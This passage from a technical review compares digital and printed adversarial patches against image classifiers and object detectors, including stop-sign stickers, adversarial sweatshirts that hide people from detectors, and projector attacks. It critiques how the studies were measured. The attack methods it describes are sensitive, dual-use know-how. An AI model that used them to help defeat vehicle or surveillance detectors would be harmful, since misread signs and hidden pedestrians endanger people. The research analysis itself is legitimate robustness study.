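Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, found that the difference in appearance between shrunken pastes and photographed prints grew with distance. They replaced simple shrinking with a model of the air, the blurring filter, the sensor and the camera's own enhancements such as sharpening and contrast. It has only 15 adjustable numbers, which they fitted to photographs of printed pictures at various distances. For the air they use

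*I*(*d*) = *I*·e^(−*βd*) + *S*·(1 − e^(−*βd*)),

where *I* is the colour close up, *S* the colour of the sky behind the object, *d* the distance and *β* a number that rises with haze. With a visibility of 20 kilometres, *β* is about 0.0002 per metre, so 40 metres of air replaces less than 1% of the patch's light. In fog with 200 metres' visibility it replaces about half. On a clear day, then, most of the difference they saw at such distances probably came from the camera.

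They also had trouble making one patch work at different distances. Close to the camera, both the coarse pattern and the fine texture can affect the detector, but from far away only the coarse pattern is visible, and the best coarse pattern for 40 metres may be wrong for 4. They used coarse detail for the long distances and fine detail for the short ones. A gap measured at one distance is therefore weak evidence of the gap at another. Hartnett and colleagues consider sensitivity to scale a plausible reason their desert patches failed, though they found it hard to test directly.

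Bagley and colleagues built patches from larger blocks of even colour so that shrinking would weaken them less. In the pasted test, their best patch cut AP to 16%, while the older design by Thys and colleagues cut it to 25%. The block patches also did better at most distances in their tests with a screen and cardboard figures, at 2 to 9 metres. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but with large, irregular jumps. Bagley and colleagues suggest camera losses and ambient light as causes. The camera is the likelier of the two, because the laboratory's lighting was controlled and patches on a screen, unlike paper ones, don't dim with the room.

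### The same patches through six cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed printed patches with two ordinary cameras and four smartphones and ran the YOLOv5 detector on the pictures. One volunteer carried a patch and another stood beside them without one. Each patch appeared in 20 pictures per camera, five in each of four sessions, so one picture changes a patch's success rate on that camera by 5 percentage points. The table also gives each patch's success rate when software pasted it into the INRIA pedestrian photographs. AdvPatch is the design by Thys and colleagues, T-SEA is a patch meant to work against many detectors, and CAP is Wei and colleagues' own.

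| Patch | Pasted | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Printed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch | 19.7% | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 44.5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| CAP | 54.4% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

Wei and colleagues stress that AdvPatch's result ranged from 0% on the iPhone to 35% on the Canon. With 20 pictures per camera, this is weak evidence for a camera effect. If all six cameras were equivalent and the pictures independent, a spread at least this wide would occur about one time in ten. Their photographs of a single scene give some further support for a camera effect, since the detector's confidence varied between cameras much more for the person with the patch than for the person without one.

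T-SEA lost nearly all its effect in print, while CAP succeeded far more often in print than when pasted. However, the two tests used different confidence thresholds. Wei and colleagues list 0.001 for the pasted scores, which counts even very faint detections, and their project page gives 0.25 for the experiments with the six devices. The pasted test also covers 855 people in many scenes, while the printed test covers a single volunteer.

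Scoring may also explain part of T-SEA's collapse. T-SEA tends to make the detector draw several boxes on one person. In the printed test, a box around half of the body counted as finding the person. In the pasted test, success depended on the number of correct detections, and a box around half of the body may not overlap the true box enough to count as correct.

In their pasted tests, Wei and colleagues also passed the patched photographs through software that imitates a camera's processing, at four settings. The attacks' success rates mostly rose, although they describe this processing as a natural defence that weakens attacks. AdvPatch went from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%, and CAP from 54.4% to between 57.4% and 73.8%. The success rate of random noise also rose, from 7.3% to between 8.5% and 14.9%, so some of the increase came from the processing making people harder to detect with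 any patch. The claim that processing weakens attacks fits T-SEA better when measured in AP, which rose from 21.2% to between 22.8% and 27.0%, meaning that the detector did better.

To make CAP, Wei and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate six adjustable steps of camera processing, including the tone curve, colour correction and noise removal. The software then alternated between improving the patch for 20 steps and searching for 20 steps for the camera settings that weakened it most. The printed patch succeeded in 95.8% of pictures, compared with 70.0% for a version made with no simulated camera and 68.3% for one made with random camera settings. Adding random camera variation, as in EOT, therefore brought no benefit here, and the gain came from optimising against the worst settings. The simulation leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity, which they acknowledge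 as a limitation.

They also tested extra JPEG compression, a step in the camera's processing, as a defence against both kinds of patch. On pasted patches it changed the detector's AP by less than a point. On printed patches it raised the attack's success rate from 70.0% to 90.8% for the version without a simulated camera and from 68.3% to 89.2% for the version with random settings. It lowered the full version's rate from 95.8% to 93.3%. Without a compressed control patch, it's unclear whether compression helped the patches or made the volunteer harder to detect.

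The end-to-end study concluded from its weak stickers that patches must be optimised in the physical world, with a projector and a camera, to work reliably there. CAP is a counterexample because it was produced with software alone and still worked through six cameras. Both results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' inference that the camera causes most of the loss, but neither study measured the camera's share separately. Measuring it would require photographing one print through several cameras at the same moment, pasting the patch into the matching patch-free photographs, and scoring the printed and pasted versions by the same rule.

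## Printed images and stickers against classifiers since 2016

The first print experiments attacked classifiers. These tests were easier to run because the experimenters could crop each photograph to the object and check only whether the label had changed. Cropping and checking only the label also made the results harder to apply to detectors, and researchers argued about this in 2017.

### Whole pictures on office paper

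For *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They altered whole pictures, not patches, in three ways. The "fast" method takes a single step:

*x*ₐ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*J*),

where *x* is the original picture, *J* is the classifier's error on the correct label, and ∇*J* is the direction in which each pixel value would have to move to raise that error. Every value moves up or down by exactly *ε*, on a scale of 0 to 255. The basic iterative method moves each value by only 1 at a time and recalculates the direction after every step, without ever going further than *ε* from the original. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label that the classifier considered least probable.

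Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered pictures side by side on a 600-dpi office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone from roughly straight ahead in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each sheet let software straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures. They used 102 pictures for each combination of method and *ε*, and usually lost 3 to 6% of them because the software couldn't find a corner.

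To score the results they defined the destruction rate, the share of working adversarial images that stop working after printing and photographing:

Among the pictures that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong when altered, *d* is the fraction it gets right again when the altered picture is printed and photographed.

If 50 altered files fool the classifier and it labels 20 of them correctly after printing, the destruction rate is 40%. Kurakin and colleagues measured this rate on randomly chosen pictures and on a selected set in which the classifier labeled every clean file correctly and mislabeled every altered file with a confidence of at least 0.8.

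| Destruction rate | *ε* = 2 | *ε* = 4 | *ε* = 8 | *ε* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, random pictures | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, random pictures | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class, random pictures | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Fast, selected pictures | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative, selected pictures | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
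| Least-likely class, selected pictures | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

Every altered file among the selected pictures had fooled the classifier before printing, so the destruction rate equals the gap between digital and printed success rates. Larger changes mostly survived printing better, and those made by the crude fast method survived best at every strength.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the iterative changes. The fast method changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed, whereas small steps produce a finer pattern that depends on exact values, which printing and photographing alter. The explanation is supported by the results for pictures whose files fooled the classifier with high confidence. Selecting such pictures helped the fast method but raised the basic iterative method's destruction rate at *ε* = 16 from 40.4% to 60.0%. The classifier's high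 confidence on those files seems to have come partly from details too fine to print.

They also applied digital changes to 1,000 altered pictures, all at *ε* = 16. Changing brightness or contrast stopped less than 5% of the images made with the fast and basic iterative methods from fooling the classifier, and less than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80 or 90% of the images made with iterative methods. This suggests that the camera's loss of fine detail weakened the attacks more than uneven exposure did, although a uniform change of brightness does not imitate the colour errors of ink.

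A weakness of the destruction rate is that a photograph may fool the classifier for reasons unrelated to the attack. The classifier also mislabeled some clean pictures that it had labeled correctly before printing. Kurakin and colleagues photographed clean prints too, so this effect can be subtracted. The table shows how often the classifier was right on the random pictures at *ε* = 16, and the last two columns give the accuracy lost to the alteration alone.

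| Method | Clean file | Altered file | Clean print | Altered print | Lost in the file | Lost in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 49.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 53.0 points | 23.9 points |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 78.4 points | 11.1 points |

The ranking of the attacks reversed when the images were printed. The strongest digital attack became the weakest, while the fast method lost less than 6 points.

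Kurakin and colleagues did not try to prepare their pictures for printing, so they describe their rates as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve. They also demonstrated some prints on a phone app that ran a different classifier. The app misclassified some of them, but they gave no success rate.

### Glasses, a toaster and a turtle

Sharif and colleagues prepared their attack for printing. They could change only the pixels on a pair of spectacle frames, but could change those by a large amount. They used a non-printability score (NPS) to penalise colours that a printer could not reproduce. According to Athalye and colleagues, the software searched for one pattern that worked across a set of front-facing portraits. The attacker then wore the printed frames.

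The same face wears the frames in the digital and printed tests, so the two can be well matched. The printed test is also easy, because the frames were fitted to one face and one orientation, and the photographer stood close and took a single photo for each image. Success under these conditions shows that a strong printed pattern can still work when photographed, but gives little evidence of how well it would work from across a street.

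Brown and colleagues, who made the first adversarial patch, reported detailed digital results and almost no printed ones. They trained patches to make five ImageNet classifiers report a toaster. They trained some patches on all five classifiers and others on one, and they trained a black-box version on four and tested it on the fifth. For each patch size, software inserted the patch at random places in 400 random test images. The control was a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers much less often than the patches did.

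Brown and colleagues printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. VGG16, an image classifier, labelled the scene a banana with 97% confidence without the patch and a toaster with 99% confidence with it. They also provide a video but no success rate for the printed patch, so the gap between digital and printed results is unknown. They advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright, the same rotation limit that Schack and colleagues later found.

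Brown and colleagues also tried the printed patch on a third-party phone app, where it worked only if it filled a significant part of the image. They suggest it may have done worse than in their digital black-box test because they left out the non-printability score (NPS). But the app's model was also unfamiliar and could have been harder to fool than the classifier they had held back for the digital test. Pasting the same patch into photographs and running them through the app would have separated the two causes.

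Athalye and colleagues did publish success rates for printed objects, but their 82% for the turtle and 59% for the baseball count only the photographs in which the classifier gave the label the attackers chose. It gave some other wrong label in another 16% of the turtle photographs and 31% of the baseball ones, so it misclassified the turtle 98% of the time and the baseball 90%. The attack on the baseball therefore looks much weaker when only the chosen label counts. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the chosen one, such as "revolver" or "holster" instead of "rifle" for the turtle.

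The classifier recognised the unaltered control prints of both objects in every photograph, but in simulation it recognised the unaltered objects only 68.8% of the time. The photographs may have shown easier views, because the photographers walked around the objects while software drew the simulated views at random. The success rates of the simulated attacks also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so the baseball's lower rate would not be far outside the usual range even if printing had caused no loss.

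Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors in their 3D prints. The errors varied from print to print, so a palette measured once could not have captured them. The researchers report that the random colour changes in their EOT were enough to overcome the errors.

### Stickers on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues moved the test outdoors. Their algorithm, RP2, computes a pattern from photographs of a real sign taken at different distances, angles and light levels, along with random digital changes. They argue that digital changes alone miss some physical effects. A mask confines the pattern to the sign, or to areas shaped like graffiti.

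"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" (2018) tested two kinds of printed attack on road signs: posters, which cover the entire sign with a printed copy containing the pattern, and stickers, which go onto a real sign. One classifier, LISA-CNN, was trained on 17 types of American road sign, and the other, GTSRB-CNN, on German signs with American stop signs added. For the fixed tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. For the moving tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and checked every tenth frame of the video.

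| Printed design | Classifier | Chosen wrong label, fixed positions | Chosen wrong label, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti, stop sign | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art, stop sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art, stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster of a right-turn sign with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | 73.3% | not tested |

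The classifiers classified the unaltered signs correctly in these tests. Each rate comes from 15 positions, so one photograph changes it by almost 7 percentage points. The graffiti stickers failed in five positions, four of them at 5 feet, the shortest distance. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that the stickers may not have matched their planned regions. Photographs taken up close also show the most detail of the sign's lettering, so a small misplacement could matter more there.

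Stickers on household objects also fooled Inception v3, which classified a microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

These figures can't be used to calculate the gap between digital and printed success rates, because Eykholt and colleagues report only printed rates. They pasted the pattern digitally while making it, but the first test they scored used the real sign. They compare the altered sign with a clean one rather than with one carrying plain black rectangles, and plain rectangles might well account for some of the successes when any wrong label counts.

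The high rates also depend on cropping. The experimenters got them by cropping every photograph by hand to match the clean pictures used to make the pattern. When they cropped at random, keeping most or all of the sign in view, the art stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, down from 100% and 80%. LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label of some kind 90% of the time, and GTSRB-CNN did so 100% of the time. A car's software has to find the sign before it can crop the picture, and whether the attack would survive that step was later disputed.

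### The dispute over stop signs and detectors

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues began by photographing stop signs from a car. They cropped 100 of the signs and altered the crops to hide the signs from the YOLO detector, using the fast method, the iterative method and L-BFGS, which searches for a small change that still fools the detector. They then printed the crops on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which imitates a full-sized sign several metres away.

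| Printed stop signs | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that an altered sign works only within a narrow range of distances, so a car that combines many frames would still recognise it. The table supports this at 1.5 metres, where the detector found altered signs about as often as clean ones. But at 0.5 metres, the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate. The 1.5-metre results are based on few pictures, because YOLO found only 28 of the 100 clean prints at that distance.

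A destruction rate of 32% is 21 out of 65, and 86% is 24 out of 28, so the researchers seem to have counted only signs whose clean print the detector found at the same distance. The formula in the paper starts from clean files instead, but counting from clean prints is fairer because it leaves out signs the detector would have missed anyway. Starting from the files would have left at most 11 signs. YOLO found only 11% of the clean crops as files but 65% of their prints at 0.5 metres, probably because a sheet of paper in a room gave the sign a contrasting background that a tight crop lacks. Printing made the signs easier to find even without an attack, so subtracting one test's result from the other's would not isolate the effect of ink and camera.

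Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector misread one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and otherwise recognised the altered signs about as well as the clean prints. They used no EOT or similar preparation, and they acknowledge that their attack on YOLO wasted effort on parts of its output unrelated to stop signs. Their result therefore applies to simple attacks, as they partly say, and does not show what a better attack could do.

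In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on photographs and videos that Eykholt's team had made of its altered road signs, including full-resolution copies that the team supplied, without printing any new signs. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu, Sibai and colleagues present frames and videos instead of success rates, arguing that the effects were too strong to need significance tests.

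Lu and colleagues argue that a classifier tested on hand-cropped images is a poor stand-in for a detector. Cropping a sign to its edges and resizing it removes most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector rarely places its box so exactly, so the pattern can appear in many positions within the box. The classifiers took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64, so an attacker may have to change more pixels to fool YOLO. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a printed object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

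Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues replied two months later with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). They made new stickers for the detector YOLOv2 and showed photographs and a short video in which it found the stop sign only when the camera was close. The note gave no success rates, but their longer paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), reports them and explains what had changed. The software now minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any of YOLO's boxes, and it moved and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. Without the random movement, early patterns failed as soon as the sign left its original place in the picture, which is close to what Lu's team had predicted.

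For the new test, they filmed each sign starting from 30 feet away until it left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector did not detect a stop sign. They made the patterns for YOLOv2 and ran Faster R-CNN on the recordings without adapting the patterns to it.

| Frames without a detected stop sign | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
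|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Two stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These rates include any frame in which the detector would also have missed an ordinary sign. That may matter because YOLO had missed many clean prints in Lu's test, and the Faster R-CNN program discarded every box with a confidence below 80%. Each cell also comes from only a few seconds of video. Still, the detectors, especially Faster R-CNN, missed the sign much less often outdoors than in the laboratory. Both tests used prints, so a laboratory print test can overestimate how well an attack works on the street, just as a pasted test can.

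Lu's team tested detectors on signs designed to fool classifiers, while Eykholt's team tested them on signs designed to fool a detector, so both results can be correct. The attack had to be redesigned for detectors, which supports Lu's technical argument. The hope that detectors might be immune to such attacks was gone by the end of the year.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs. They used 12 of the videos to optimise patterns against Faster R-CNN and kept the other ten for checking and testing. Software fitted each pattern to the tilt and brightness of the sign in every frame. All three of the patterns they produced reliably fooled the detector when software put them into the videos. They then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real 30-inch sign and drove past. The first two worked only occasionally. The third worked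 better but was much more extreme.

This is the only experiment in the dispute that tested the same patterns both pasted and printed. The software stopped improving the first two patterns once they fooled the detector in 90% of the checking images, but it ran the third for a long fixed number of steps. The extra steps could add little to a digital score that was already high, yet the pattern became more effective on paper. When several patterns all succeed in the pasted test, that test can't show which will still work when printed. The evidence for the third pattern is thin. The detector missed the sign in one drive, where it stood in front of a tree, and Lu and colleagues suspect that poor contrast with the leaves contributed to the miss.

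### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

These rates probably do not hold for current models. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and distinguishes 17 signs, and the version of Inception v3 that Athalye and colleagues attacked correctly labels 78% of ImageNet pictures. Newer models could be harder to fool with old prints, though newer attacks could produce more effective prints.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) returns to traffic-sign classifiers with a simpler design, one or two black or white stickers in the same position on every sign. These stickers avoid colours that are hard to print. The study reports average confidence scores, so its results can't be compared directly with the 2017 success rates.

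Yuan and Zhang's printed patches are closer to the early experiments because they had to make an image classifier output a chosen label. In 2026 the patches succeeded in 45.3% of photographs, compared with 100% for Eykholt's poster. But Yuan and Zhang made each patch for a single view, while Eykholt's team designed the poster to work from many distances and angles, so the lower rate is not evidence that classifiers have become more robust.

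For vision-language models, which take a text prompt along with the picture, a patch's success rate also depends on the prompt's wording, as Shrestha and colleagues showed in pasted tests on CLIPSeg. A fair comparison would need the same prompt in the printed test, the pasted test and the control.

The method Lu's team used in October 2017 is an easy first check, because anyone with the original photographs and videos can run a current model on them without printing anything. The result would show whether the old prints still fool the model, but a low success rate for the attack would not show that the model is safe. Eykholt's team fooled the detectors that had read its first signs correctly just by redesigning the pattern.

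## Printed patches against person and object detectors

A detector produces hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes for each picture, and many of them overlap the same person. A final step, called non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards the others that overlap it. If a patch spoils only the best box, the next best takes its place, so the patch has to lower the scores of all of them. For *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu and colleagues therefore used a loss with a term for every candidate:

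*L* = Σᵢ max(*S*ᵢ + 1, 0)²,

where *S*ᵢ is the score of candidate *i*, and a positive score means that the box counts as containing an object. A candidate with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a score of 0 adds 1, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The optimiser therefore wastes no effort on boxes that the detector would discard anyway. It averages the loss over many photographs and random changes to the patch, as in EOT.

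### Posters and sweatshirts

Wu and colleagues optimised their patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people and first scored them in a pasted test. Their controls included a grey rectangle, a rectangle of random pixels and a crop from a Georges Seurat painting, chosen here because the crop looks much like the patch they had optimised against YOLOv2. The table gives AP for people, and its Faster R-CNN column is for the version the paper calls R50-FPN.

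| Pasted onto each person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Random pixels | 52.0 | 70.0 | 59.8 |
| Grey rectangle | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Seurat painting | 43.4 | 62.6 | 51.6 |
| Patch optimised against YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |

The patch cut YOLOv2's AP by 52.9 points and the grey rectangle cut it by 15.6, so merely covering part of each person accounts for about 30% of the effect. On Faster R-CNN, the grey rectangle accounts for more than half of the drop (32.2 of 60.7 points).

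For the printed test, Wu and colleagues made ten posters and photographed people holding them at 15 places. They took four pictures of each poster at each place, using two distances and two poster heights. This gave them 600 photographs, and they took another 30 without a poster. They counted an attack as a success if the detector drew no box on the person, as a partial success if its box covered less than half of the person, and otherwise as a failure.

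The patch optimised against YOLOv2 was the strongest poster by AP, and it had been among the strongest in the pasted test. Wu and colleagues found that pasted and printed results correlated well overall, but that every patch lost some of its effect in print. The loss varied widely across detectors. The pasted patch had cut Faster R-CNN's AP to about a quarter of its original value, but the posters only slightly degraded that detector, which was the most robust of all those tested. The most vulnerable was FCOS, a newer design that none of the patches had been optimised against.

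Subtracting one AP from the other does not give the size of the loss. For the posters, Wu and colleagues ignored every box that did not touch the person holding the patch, so false boxes elsewhere did not lower the AP. The people in the photographs also differed, since COCO includes crowds and small, half-hidden figures, while each poster was held up for the camera.

Four of the ten posters had performed well in the pasted test, three were variants that tested the training method, and three were controls. One variant had been optimised without EOT's random changes, except for resizing. It did worse than the normal patch by AP, but the difference was smaller by success rate, so EOT helped less on paper in this experiment than it did for Jan and colleagues' printed pictures.

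The most useful control was the YOLOv2 patch held upside down. It has the same colours, size, ink and paper as the upright patch and hides the same part of the body, so any extra effect of the upright poster must come from the arrangement of its pattern. The upside-down poster performed poorly. Wu and colleagues concluded that the patch exploits something specific the detector has learned, and that a busy pattern of the same kind isn't enough. The other two controls were a white poster and the Seurat painting.

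They then printed eight designs on clothes and photographed a person wearing them at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. They took 320 photographs with adversarial clothes and 40 without. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded in about 50% of photographs against YOLOv2 and did not work well against other detectors. With 40 photographs per design, a 50% success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points if the photographs are independent. Photographs from the same place are not independent, so the error is probably larger.

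AP fell more sharply than one would expect from the success rate, because the detector often found the wearer but split them into several partial boxes. Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones, and repeating the pattern over the whole garment did not make it less effective. FCOS, the easiest detector to fool with posters, resisted the clothes. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a shirt looks more like the clothing in the detector's training pictures than a poster does.

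In the control photographs for the clothes, the person wore no special pattern. The controls included no sweatshirt with the pattern upside down or with a Seurat painting, so the 50% is a raw success rate, and part of it may come from wearing any loud print on the chest.

### Did the camera cause the loss?

Wu and colleagues considered three reasons why their printed patches did worse than their pasted ones. The camera might blur, pixelate and compress the pattern, the pasted patches might benefit from artificial edges, or the prints might look different from the files. They attributed the gap to the camera because their paper dolls still did worse than the pasted patches, even though the printouts looked faithful to the files.

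The doll test removed wind, outdoor light and the difficulty of holding a poster straight, yet the dolls did only a little better than the posters. Those conditions therefore weakened the patches only slightly, at least against YOLOv2, the only detector in the doll test.

But the dolls can't separate the camera's effect from the printer's, because every doll was both printed and photographed. They also can't rule out an effect from the patch's edge, which was real on the paper patch and artificial on the pasted one. The case against the printer rests on how the prints looked to people. Shrestha and colleagues measured a loss of nearly half the colours' vividness on a different printer, and Jan and colleagues raised the success rate of their printed pictures from 78% to 91% by changing printers. The evidence about cameras is also mixed. Blurring a patch weakens it, but when Wei and colleagues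 ran pasted patches through software that imitates a camera's processing, most of them worked slightly better.

The printed figures may also be easier or harder to detect than the original photographs, regardless of what they wear. Lu and colleagues, for example, found that YOLO detected stop signs far more often in print than in digital files. With 20 pictures, one extra miss changes a success rate by 5 percentage points.

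Scanning the printed patch on a flatbed scanner and pasting the scan into the 20 pictures would separate the printer's effect from the camera's. The scan would include the effects of the ink but not those of the camera's lens, tone curve or compression. If it worked nearly as well as the original file, that would support Wu and colleagues' explanation. They did not try this, so their explanation remains plausible but untested.

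### Ten stickers and a projector

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, the same patches lowered the detectors' average confidence by 0.31 when pasted digitally and by 0.07 when printed as stickers. The averages come from five objects (a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant) and two detectors, with a different attack for each detector. The stickers were printed on heavy paper with an industrial press that costs about $35,000, so a cheap office printer can't be the reason for their weaker effect.

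| Confidence | YOLOv3, no patch | YOLOv3, pasted | YOLOv3, printed | Faster R-CNN, no patch | Faster R-CNN, pasted | Faster R-CNN, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

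Most of the stickers' effect was on the cup. Both detectors' confidence scores for the plant rose slightly when it had a sticker, which shows how much a score can move for reasons unrelated to the attack. The comparison did not include a plain sticker as a control.

These figures are confidences, so the gap in success rate between the pasted patches and the stickers depends heavily on the detection threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches hide two of the ten objects and the stickers hide none, a gap of 20 percentage points. At 0.75, the pasted patches hide five and the stickers one, a gap of 40 points. At 0.9, the detectors miss the two potted plants even without a patch, so those are excluded. The pasted patches hide all eight remaining objects and the stickers two, a gap of 75 points.

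To explain the loss, the researchers compared pasted patches with photographs of the printed ones, using three patches and three cameras. Almost every pixel differed, but most pixels also change between two photographs of an untouched scene, so the size of the changes is more informative than their number. The largest change in any pixel averaged 221 (out of 255) between pasted and printed patches, and 75 between repeated photographs. The overall difference, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes, was 14,218 and 8,264 respectively. If both figures cover the same area, random variation in the camera would account for about a third of the squared difference, and ink, placement and light for the rest. Nobody has shown how much of this change in the images matters to a detector.

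*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* describes another experiment, which attacked Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD with a different kind of patch that an image generator keeps close to natural pictures. On a potted plant, the pasted patch lowered RetinaNet's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 and the sticker lowered it to 0.86, so the sticker kept 60% of the effect. It kept a third on SSD and a quarter on Faster R-CNN. The pasted patches were themselves weak, and none brought the plant's confidence below 0.6.

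The proposed remedy, a system called PAPLA, uses a projector instead of a printer. It projects a pattern onto the object, photographs the scene and runs the detector on the photograph. The software then changes the pattern to lower the detector's confidence, projects the new version and repeats the process. Each pattern's score therefore includes the effects of real light and a real lens. In a test against YOLOv3 with one lens, the projected patches reduced confidence to 0 for the stop sign, cup and plant and to 0.04 for the car. Stickers of patches made in software left confidence at 0.96 or higher for all four objects. Outdoors, the projected patches hid a parked car from YOLOv4 completely and lowered its confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39.

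This comparison doesn't establish that the loop caused the improvement, because the projector also replaced the sticker. Projected light brightens the object and spills onto its surroundings. By the same measure of overall difference, the pictures with projections differed from the clean ones about four times as much as those with stickers (26,296 against 6,606). Projecting the patch made in software and printing the patch produced by the loop would help separate the two causes. Projecting plain white light could serve as a control.

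The test conditions also favoured the projector. In 81 runs on a 33-centimetre model car, the detector's median loss of confidence was 0.65% when the camera was 0.5 metres away, 15.91% at 1 metre and 76.53% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed the car even without a patch, so the attack worked best near the limit of the detector's range. On six cups of different colours, the projected patch removed all of the detector's confidence when the cup was white, light grey or yellow, and less than half when it was orange or blue. The method needs a still object, a clear line of sight and a solid surface, and the researchers recommend printed patches for moving objects.

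### Plain squares on a vase and a stop sign

The clearest evidence about control patches comes from two experiments that used only printed patches. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, tried to hide a green vase from YOLOv2. They attached two-inch squares of paper to a sheet of Plexiglas between the camera and the vase, fixed the camera's focus, exposure and white balance, and changed three things: the distance from the vase to the sheet, the patch's position and the light bulb. This made 20 combinations. They took 500 frames for each and scored a patch by

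*S* = average of (*f*₀ − *f*ₚ) / *n*,

where *f*₀ is the number of detections without a patch, *f*ₚ the number with it, *n* the number of frames, and the average runs over all the combinations. A patch that always hides a vase the detector would otherwise always find scores 1. A negative score means that the patch helped the detector.

Three patches optimised in software scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135, and a square of white copy paper scored 0.241. The paper had a larger effect than the third patch and almost half the effect of the best one. Subtracting the paper's score leaves about 0.30 for the best patch.

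YOLOv2's own errors make the scores harder to interpret. With an LED bulb and the vase one inch from the sheet, it missed the unpatched vase in all 500 frames but found it in all 500 with the white square. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest that any partial covering may give the detector some context for an object that fills the view. The patch that scored 0.424 also made YOLOv2 detect the vase twice in most frames of one combination, once in the upper half and once in the lower, which gave 955 detections in 500 frames. If each frame counted for at most one detection, that patch would score about 0.47.

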